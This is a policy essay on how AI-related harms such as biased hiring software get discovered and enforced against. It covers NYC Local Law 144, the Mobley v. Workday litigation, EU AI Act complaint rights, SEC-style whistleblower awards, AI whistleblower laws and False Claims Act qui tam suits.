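The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 50% of the weight, the CV 30% and references 20%, so the law applies. The other gives the score 40% and an interviewer's rating 60%, so it doesn't. Applicants to both employers fill in the same form and can't see the weights. Each employer decides for itself whether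 the law covers its use of the tool, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, tested how much an applicant could find out. In autumn 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

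The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, never heard of the law, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Some employers may also send their notices only after a person applies, which the students did not do. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

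The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered. Another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, so the law did change some behaviour. The researchers could not tell, however, whether the human reviewers who took over were any fairer.

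Employers with bad results have a reason not to post them. As the researchers read Local Law 144, breaking it costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a posted audit could become evidence in a much more expensive federal discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If that is typical, the applicants with the strongest grounds for complaint are the least likely to find a posted audit.

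### Why the city received only two complaints

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. The auditors called 311, the city's public information line, and tried to complain about hiring tools. Only three of twelve test calls reached DCWP, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), which matches the 75% failure rate reported by DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the auditor to send the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

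This was bad administration, but it can't account for most of the missing complaints. If a quarter of real complaints got through, the two that DCWP received imply that people made about eight. Twelve calls is a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 5%, which would imply about 40 complaints. Even that would be very few over two years in a city of more than eight million people.

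The simplest explanation for the small number of complaints is that applicants rarely know enough to complain. Trained students with half an hour per employer usually could not find the documents, and most applicants wouldn't know to look. The city's website also gave no clear instructions for this kind of complaint, which may have discouraged people. Applicants gain little by complaining, because they can't sue under the law and any fine goes to the city. Violations may also be uncommon, as DCWP suggested when it told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak evidence because the agency relied on complaints and received almost none.

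A survey could help separate these explanations by asking rejected applicants whether they knew software had scored them, whether they had heard of the law and whether they had tried to complain. The Comptroller recommended researching why complaints were so rare. DCWP declined, according to Timko and Schmidt, although it fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations.

Another of the Comptroller's findings concerns DCWP's own reviews rather than unaware victims. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who did them. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and the auditors did not prove any of them. Still, DCWP could have found these potential violations without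 a complaint by reading more carefully the public documents it had already opened.

The 32 companies were also the easiest to check, because Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found their audits. An employer that posted nothing would not have been on the list.

Part of the trouble was a lack of money and expertise. In testimony on a City Council bill, DCWP said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. It could have asked the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it seldom did. Sources disagree about its powers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it. The review of 32 companies suggests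 that the Comptroller was at least partly right.

In 2026, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner, and the mayor gave the department more money, more staff and a new data research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The data division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

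The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a Council bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal. A portal would fix the misdirected phone calls but would not help applicants who don't know about a violation.

### Notices and explanations

The usual remedy for hidden AI is to make companies disclose it. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain and when employers must give it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's SB5 goes further by requiring employers, from October 2027, to name the hiring tool, describe its purpose, and list the personal data it analyses and where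 that data came from.

Victims don't have to suspect anything to receive a notice like Connecticut's, so it would help people whose only problem is that they don't know AI was involved. But every applicant gets the same notice whether the tool is fair or badly biased, so it gives someone a reason to wonder about a rejection but no sign that the rejection was unlawful. The notice also has to come from the employer, and an employer that wrongly decides its tool isn't covered won't send one.

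A right to an explanation goes further, because it concerns the individual decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires US lenders to give rejected borrowers the main reasons for the refusal. Earlier versions of the Connecticut bill would have required employers to state their core reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula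 was not enough. She knew what to ask about because the phone company had told her that her credit was the problem. Few rejected job applicants are given even that much of a reason.

An honest explanation can also leave discrimination hidden. Suppose a hiring tool rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history. A woman who took 14 months off to look after a baby asks why she was turned down, and the employer tells her about the gap. The answer is true and complete, but it doesn't reveal that the same rule removed 30% of the women who applied and 10% of the men, which she would need to know to suspect sex discrimination. Explanations are better at exposing errors, such as a CV that the software misread, because the applicant already knows the correct facts.

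### The EU AI Act's right to complain

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the act to complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The complainant can be a trade union, a journalist or a competitor, which makes the right more useful for undiscovered harm than one reserved for the people affected. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work, and the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. Under the GDPR, a person whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the data protection authority to court.

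Article 86 of the act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. To use this right, a person has to believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 separately requires companies that use such systems to tell people they are doing so, and that notice would make the other rights usable.

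The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for all three. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to inform people, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The proposal did not postpone the right to complain, so under that timetable Europeans could complain about hiring software more than a year before employers have to disclose that they use it.

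### How one applicant's suspicion became a case for thousands

Lawsuits have a great advantage over individual complaints because one person who notices something can sometimes sue for everyone affected. The most important AI example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

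Mobley could have inferred little from any one of these rejections. But applicants often had to log in through a Workday page, so he could see that many employers used the same supplier. He sued Workday in 2023.

A federal court in California dismissed Mobley's case in January 2024 because his own experience did not show a broad disparity caused by a specific employment practice, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). He filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, dismissed some of his claims and let others go ahead. She found that so many rejections, some of them outside business hours, made it plausible that the software was screening people out for reasons other than their qualifications. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it hired nobody itself.

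In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide age discrimination claim for applicants aged 40 or over, a step with a low legal bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that the tools worked differently for different employers and that applicants had different qualifications. The court replied that the applicants shared one injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim, and a 2026 ruling let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

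Mobley has not won, and hidden AI is again a problem for the case. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence of this for the great majority of those who joined. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. Among the employers in the plaintiffs' statements, Workday counts 112 that had done so and nearly 500 that had not. It argues that applicants describe the same outcomes from both kinds of employer, either rejection or silence.

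These are a defendant's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until March 2027. But if Workday's count is right, fewer than one in five of those employers had turned on a disputed feature, and applicants had no way to tell which employers had. Workday also points out that the data handed over in the case don't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. One person's suspicion was enough to start the case, but winning it may depend on records that neither he nor the other 15,000 people have seen.

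Victims also have to discover the harm in time to act. A worker in the United States usually has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law behind the Eightfold case, gives victims two years to sue from the day they discover the violation, but never more than five years from the violation. An applicant who learns in 2032 about a secret report from 2026 can no longer sue.

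### Harms that federal courts won't compensate

Some people who do find out still can't sue. US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly to inaccurate data. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had been adding alerts to people's files if their first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without comparing birth dates or anything else. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell him a car.

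Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to lenders or other businesses during the period in question, and the court held that these people had a concrete injury, much like defamation. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. The court ruled five to four that those people could not claim damages for the company's carelessness, comparing the alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

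The 6,332 argued that they had faced a risk that TransUnion would send the alerts. The court noted that they had offered no evidence that they even knew about the alerts, and found it hard to see how a risk they didn't know about could have injured them. This rule is unfortunate for undiscovered harm, because better concealment weakens the victims' claims. If a hiring vendor wrongly labels a million people as unreliable but has so far sent the label to employers for only 200,000, the other 800,000 probably can't get damages in federal court.

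*TransUnion* blocks fewer cases than it may appear to. It does not bind state courts, which set their own rules on who can sue, and a public agency can sue without having been injured. It also doesn't block Mobley's suit, because losing a fair chance at a job is a concrete injury. The 1,853 people did not each have to prove that they had known about the alert. Ramirez noticed the problem, and others who may never have heard of it shared in the award. Class actions can therefore compensate unaware victims if at least one victim finds out and the harm extends beyond the company's own files.

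### Suits by consumer organisations in Europe

European law lets a case go ahead even if no victim knows about the harm. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved consumer organisations can sue a company in their own name, and the AI Act is one of the laws they can enforce this way. An organisation that only wants a court to stop the practice doesn't have to prove that any customer lost money or that the company was careless.

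Somebody at the organisation still has to suspect a violation and produce whatever evidence is reasonably available before the court can order the company to hand over more. The directive protects consumers, so it's doubtful whether it covers job applicants.

Compensation is harder, because each country decides whether consumers are included automatically or have to sign up. The difference matters most for small losses. In the earlier example of pricing software that overcharged customers by $72 million a year, the company would repay $720,000 if customers have to sign up and 1% do. If the case includes everyone who doesn't opt out, the company could have to repay the full $72 million.

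### What complaints do well

Complaints are still useful despite these limits. An agency spends very little on them until one arrives, and each one identifies a specific company and event to investigate. Complaints can also reveal problems that no one thought to write a rule or test for. And people who complain or sue may get a remedy, whereas none of the money from a fine under Local Law 144 goes to the applicant.

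Complaints and lawsuits also draw on things that only the person affected can notice. In 2020 a woman applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and was immediately rejected. She reapplied with a more recent date of birth but an otherwise identical application, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC took up her case and alleged that the software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 applicants in total. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among the rejected applicants.

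Her experiment worked because the alleged rule was crude. The software immediately rejected everyone over a fixed age, so changing one date reversed the result. If it had only taken a few points off older applicants' scores, she might well have been rejected both times and concluded that her age had nothing to do with it.

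## Paying insiders to report to a regulator

If software rejects every applicant over a fixed age, the person who set the limit knows about it without having to submit test applications, and so do colleagues who tested the software or looked at its results. A regulator can encourage these insiders to come forward by offering protection or awards. Protection reduces what they lose by reporting, for example by making it illegal to fire them. A whistleblower award gives them something to gain, usually a share of the penalty their information leads to. Most whistleblower laws written for AI offer only protection, so the evidence on awards comes mainly from finance.

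### How the SEC pays for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the whistleblower award programme that AI proposals usually copy. Congress authorised the programme after Bernie Madoff's $65 billion Ponzi scheme came to light.

Under the rules in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers must volunteer a tip before the SEC asks for the information, and the information must come from their own knowledge or analysis. An outsider who spots fraud in public accounts can therefore qualify, but 62% of whistleblowers are insiders, according to SEC figures in Beri and Baker (2026), *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. People who want to stay anonymous can report through a lawyer.

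SEC staff screen the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators, who may open a new case or use the information in an existing one. If the case results in more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, the SEC generally posts a notice, and people who think they contributed can claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision on each claim, and the commission issues the final order.

The total award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, however many whistleblowers share it. The SEC pays more to whistleblowers who provided important information, helped during the investigation or used the company's own reporting system. It pays less to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and neither of these reasons for a reduction applies, the whistleblower normally gets the full 30%. A single whistleblower would therefore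 usually receive $3 million from a case that collects $10 million.

Employers may not retaliate against people who report to the SEC, and the agency can take action against those that do. It also tries to keep whistleblowers' identities secret. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes three people who reported the brokerage Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money and remained anonymous even after sharing an $83 million award. Merrill paid a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the award came two years later.

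### What the programme has achieved

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. It rejected claims from 275 others, so roughly one claimant in seven succeeded. One successful claimant had identified key witnesses and documents but received no money, because the SEC had collected nothing from the violator by the time of the final order.

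SEC whistleblower awards vary a great deal from year to year, and an insider deciding whether to report has to allow for that uncertainty. Awards totaled $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, a recovery from 2025, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. But it granted no awards in the first quarter of 2026, according to the headline of Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

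The SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* puts total whistleblower awards at almost $2 billion by the end of fiscal year 2023. Adding the three years since gives about $2.4 billion. Because awards can't exceed 30% of the money collected, the cases behind them must have brought in at least $8 billion. Some of that money would probably have come in without the whistleblowers, since a tip can earn an award for helping an investigation already under way.

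The programme also can't grow much faster than the SEC's own enforcement. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. Even if the SEC had collected all of that money and paid whistleblowers the maximum award in every case, the awards would have totalled about $330 million.

These totals don't show whether companies now break the law less often. More awards could mean that insiders expose more fraud or that there is more fraud to expose. Grunewald calls the programme's effect on violations "understudied", but reports that existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare, before and after 2010, companies whose employees gained a new reason to report that year with similar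 companies whose employees did not.

Paying insiders to report could allow smaller fines to deter violations. In the earlier example, a company that gained $2 million from a violation had a 2% chance of being caught, so deterring it took a $100 million fine. If awards brought enough insiders forward to raise that chance to 10%, a $20 million fine would be enough.

### Do private lawyers choose the cases?

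*AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, a 2024 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published on Schneier on Security, argues that the SEC has created a conflict of interest similar to one in ancient Rome. Rome sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors, who had little reason to care what happened to taxpayers in the long run. The essay draws on the legal scholar Alexander Platt, who found that the SEC relies on a few law firms to help set its investigative priorities. One practice, led by a former SEC official, won about 20% of all awards through 2022.

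Beri and Baker report that Platt describes a team of 30 to 50 people handling tens of thousands of tips a year. Staff with so little time are likely to start with tips from lawyers they trust. Those lawyers make the most money from cases with large penalties, which are not always the cases that matter most to the public. A case against an unlawful hiring tool might attract no lawyer if it can bring a fine of only $375,000, even if the tool had screened 100,000 applicants.

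According to the essay, companies could also pay whistleblower firms to investigate their competitors, and a firm that finds a violation could offer to keep quiet for a fee. Ransomware gangs have already threatened to report their victims to the SEC. AI could make these problems worse by letting people produce plausible tips from public documents at almost no cost.

Much of this has good replies. Lawyers who take a share of an award earn nothing from a weak tip, so they have a reason to screen out bad cases before they reach the SEC. The SEC decides which cases to bring, requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims. One reader commented under the essay that a company can concentrate its influence on a single regulator, but can't pay off every bounty-seeker who might report it.

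Many of the tips also came from two people, who sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding theirs, the total rose from under 11,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025. That is a large increase, but a better-staffed office could handle it.

Another criticism in the essay is that more tips have not produced more enforcement actions. This is weak evidence against the programme, because the number of actions depends on how many investigators the SEC has, and a good tip can strengthen a case without adding to the count. The criticism of how cases are chosen is harder to answer. An AI regulator that paid for tips would need enough staff to read the ones that don't come through a well-known lawyer.

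### Why people report, and what happens to them

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to find out what an AI programme should offer. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, then used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives.

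At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. Many also had other motives, including a grudge in at least a third of cases and money in 27%. Only Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Madoff's fraud, may have acted for money alone. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. (The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unknown.) Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, although it helped a few.

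Money may still matter, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have rewarded them. The sample also includes only famous, successful cases, so it leaves out everyone who stayed silent because they couldn't afford to lose their job. The retaliation figure may be too high, because harsh treatment can make a case famous and the sample probably omits people who reported anonymously and kept their jobs. Or it may be too low, because the sample probably also omits people whose employers frightened them into giving up.

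Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and cite other research that supports some of their findings. In one study, researchers interviewed 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry. Although the whistleblowers had sued under a law that entitled them to a share of the proceeds, their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems.

Half of the whistleblowers in these cases first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. An AI programme that paid only people who went straight to the government would penalise a normal and often useful first step. At least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, so hiring enough investigators may encourage insiders to report as well as help process their tips.

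### How large an award should be

An insider's decision can be written in the same way as a company's decision to break the law. Suppose the penalty is F, the award is a share s of it, and the chance that a tip leads to an award is q. The insider expects to receive qsF. Let M be the value they place on doing the right thing and C the cost they expect to bear. They report if

qsF + M ≥ C.

If reporting would cost an engineer $500,000 and she values doing the right thing at $200,000, she needs an expected award of at least $300,000. A colleague who faces the same cost but values doing the right thing at $600,000 will report even without an award. The best policy therefore depends on why people report, as Beri and Baker conclude from a 2009 economic model by Heyes and Kapur.

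The motive also affects how much the regulator's response matters to the person reporting. Someone who reports to clear their conscience may do so even if nobody investigates. Someone who wants to stop a harmful practice or see their employer punished gets much less from a report that the regulator ignores, so for them M rises with the chance that the regulator acts.

Money could also weaken moral motives. If the colleague felt that an award made his report look mercenary, M might fall from $600,000 to $300,000. An expected award of $100,000 would bring the total to only $400,000, and he would stay silent, although he would have reported without any award. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found that rewards generally make people more likely to report, but that the evidence on this crowding-out effect is mixed. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of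 awards probably outweigh the costs, which seems right as long as the awards are large enough to matter.

In Givati's 2016 model, which Beri and Baker also use, the best award increases with the violator's gain and with how much the whistleblower loses by reporting. Both can be very large at a leading AI developer. Breaking a rule might give the company an advantage in a valuable market, and the whistleblower might lose a highly paid job in a small industry where people know one another. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying a higher share than the SEC does, unless the penalties are large enough to make up the difference.

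Awards also need an upper limit. If an award is larger than the penalty, an employee and a company can stage a violation, pay the penalty and split the profit. If the award is 30% of the penalty, they would lose money, because a $10 million penalty would bring an award of only $3 million. An employee could still try to trap an employer into breaking the law, but Grunewald found no example of this in successful programmes.

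False tips are a separate danger. An unfounded tip wastes some of the regulator's time, but it weakens deterrence only if it leads to a penalty. In Givati's model, a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects to be fined either way. A regulator that offers higher awards therefore needs to investigate tips carefully.

### Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California already protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company. This protection covers reports of much undiscovered harm, including illegal discrimination and secret data transfers, but not reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

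California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The version that LawAI analysed before the bill passed protected reports of threats to more than 100 people, or of at least $1 billion in damage, that arose in one of four ways. LawAI thought this too narrow, because an employee who knew that a model could help terrorists use conventional explosives might have had no protection, even if the company had lied about its test results. The enacted law lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. However, these protections apply only to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers that a test was skipped would have to rely on the older California law.

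The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Smulison in *The Future of AI Regulation*. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger, even if no specific rule prohibits it. The bill had not passed when Smulison wrote.

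Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the act. The directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report through their employer's internal channel or to a public authority. The European Commission has opened an online tool for reporting AI Act violations anonymously.

Contracts can undermine these protections. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or else lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee can't know in advance whether a court will. The proposed federal act would prevent employees from signing away their rights. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government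 official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, supports protecting them but warns against relying on them in place of rules for the technology. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), Alexander argues that this would leave individuals to hold back an industry with more than $100 billion invested in moving fast. An agency that receives a report of a legal but dangerous practice may also have no power to stop it.

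None of these measures offers an award. AI insiders can sometimes use the SEC's programme, but only if the conduct also breaks securities law, for example because a company misled its investors about its AI. Securities law is meant to protect investors, and job applicants rejected by a biased tool are rarely investors in the company that made it.

### Two award programmes to compare

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. In April 2025, two US senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. As Grunewald explains, the bill would pay whistleblowers who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protect them from retaliation. Penalties would also go into a dedicated fund to pay for the staff who review the tips.

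Awards could be very large because export penalties can reach twice the value of the shipment. Someone who reports an illegal shipment worth $100 million could receive between $20 million and $60 million. The agency in charge badly needs the help, since in 2025 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

The main difficulty is collecting the money. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. US officials can't easily fine these resellers, who may not have enough money to pay anyway. The same problem would arise with a small AI company. A percentage award is attractive to insiders only if the violator can pay and is within the regulator's reach.

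In October 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced fixed payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges. Whistleblowers don't have to wait for a conviction or for the government to collect any money, and they remain eligible for larger awards from other programmes. The department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the payments to certain kinds of fraud, mainly in health care and government benefits, and excludes people who actively took part in the fraud. AI isn't on the list, but the programme could cover tips about a company that used AI to submit false medical bills.

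In *The Joker's Wild*, Edward Baker (2026) agrees that waiting years for an award is a hardship but doubts that the new programme was needed. An existing Justice Department programme already rewards reports of corporate health care fraud, and whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf. Baker expects the new programme to be less effective and less transparent than these existing options, and warns that it could weaken the rule of law.

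The overlap matters less for small cases. The older Justice Department programme pays only if the government recovers more than $1 million, so a quick fixed payment would reach some people that programme leaves out. AI laws with low fines have the same gap. But a $30,000 payment won't persuade many people to risk a career, and paying when charges are filed means some awards will go to people whose accusations later fail in court.

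### When the fine is too small to fund an award

A $1 million fine, the most that California or New York can impose for a first violation of its advanced AI law, would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000 at the usual 10 to 30 percent. If the SEC's rule applied unchanged, there would be no award, because sanctions must exceed $1 million.

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer earns $500,000 a year in salary and another $500,000 in shares. If she expects reporting to keep her out of similar work for two years, she would lose $2 million. A guaranteed award of $300,000 would cover only 15% of that. If one tip in five leads to an award, the expected payment is at most $60,000, or 3% of her loss.

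The table compares possible awards, assuming the same one-in-five chance for each.

| Award design | Payment if the tip succeeds | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% of a $1 million fine | $100,000–$300,000 | $20,000–$60,000 |
| SEC rule applied to a $1 million fine | None | None |
| Fixed payment at the Justice Department's level | $10,000–$30,000 | $2,000–$6,000 |
| Fixed $2 million from a dedicated fund | $2 million | $400,000 |
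| 10–30% of a $100 million fine | $10 million–$30 million | $2 million–$6 million |

Only the last design would cover the researcher's expected loss. Raising the fine also helps to satisfy the deterrence condition. If she could count on a 30% share and had no moral motive, she would break even at a fine of about $33 million. But legislators in both states cut their proposed fines, so an AI award programme may have to work with small ones.

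A dedicated fund can pay awards that don't depend on the size of the fine, but the existing funds don't do this. The SEC pays awards from a fund that held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, but it bases each award on what it collects in that case. An AI fund could pay a fixed amount once a court or agency confirms a serious violation. It would need a source of money besides fines, such as an annual fee on large developers, because it would take two maximum fines to pay one $2 million award.

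Such a fund would also pay out more than the violator loses, which makes staged violations profitable. A company and an employee could stage a violation with a $1 million fine, collect a $2 million award and share the difference. A large developer would be foolish to risk its reputation this way, but a small company might try. It would help to exclude people who took part in the violation and to reserve large fixed awards for violations that are hard to fake, such as concealing a serious accident.

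Another option is to base the award on what the whistleblower loses. The fund could replace two years of pay for someone forced out, up to a limit. This fits Givati's finding that awards should increase with the whistleblower's personal loss, and it would avoid paying millions to people who keep their jobs. Awards to the best-paid researchers would be expensive, but awards to everyone else would be fairly cheap.

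Protection reduces the award a regulator needs to offer. If strong protection and anonymity cut the researcher's expected loss from $2 million to $500,000, a 30% share of an $8.3 million fine would be enough at the same one-in-five chance. Moral motives would reduce the necessary award further.

Many potential AI whistleblowers also earn much less than she does. A support worker at a hiring-software company might lose $60,000 while looking for another job. The expected award from a $1 million fine could be just enough to cover that loss. Small fines are therefore a greater obstacle to finding violations at leading AI developers than at the many ordinary businesses that use AI.

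### Harms that insiders don't know about

Insiders can't report a harm that nobody inside the company has noticed, even if they would be paid for it. If an employer never compares how its hiring tool treats men and women, its employees may not know that the tool is biased. Likewise, a developer's employees may not know that an AI system has a dangerous ability if they never tested for it.

In other cases, several people each know only some of the facts. An engineer at a company like Workday may know how a ranking feature works but not which employers use it, while a recruiter may know that the feature is switched on but not what it measures. Neither knows enough to give a convincing tip, but a regulator that heard from both might be able to put the case together.

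The evidence can also lie outside the company. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reportedly made enough components for more than a million of Huawei's AI chips, in likely violation of US export rules. The case came to light when TechInsights, an independent research firm, found that a Huawei chip appeared to come from TSMC. TSMC then told the US authorities, but it had already shipped millions of chips, according to Grunewald.

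Awards could even lead companies that fear paid informants to restrict their staff's access to test results or avoid running the tests. Rules that require testing make this harder, because they ensure that somebody has seen the results. In New York, for example, the auditors whose clients never posted their results might be able to tell the city which employers were still using the hiring tools. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the same awards as other insiders, because finding wrongdoing is already their job. But an auditor chosen and paid by the employer has a reason to keep quiet, and may need an award as much as an employee does.

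## Letting private people sue on the government's behalf

A whistleblower's tip to an agency achieves nothing if officials are too busy to act on it or would rather not take on the company. A qui tam law gives the whistleblower another option by allowing a private person, called the relator, to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The name comes from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself.

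The best-studied qui tam law is the US False Claims Act. Congress passed it in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986, partly by raising the rewards for relators. The Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly avoids paying money owed to the government. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

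### How a False Claims Act suit works

Suppose a billing manager discovers that her hospital chain has overcharged Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, by $10 million. Relators, the private people who sue on the government's behalf, can't represent themselves, so she has to find a lawyer, who will often work for a share of the proceeds. The lawyer files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, so the chain doesn't know about it.

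Judge Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the seal lasts 60 days and that a court can extend it for good cause. During this time, officials investigate and decide whether to join the case. If they join, they take primary responsibility for it. If they decline, the manager can pursue it herself, although the government can still step in later. The Act also forbids her employer to retaliate against her.

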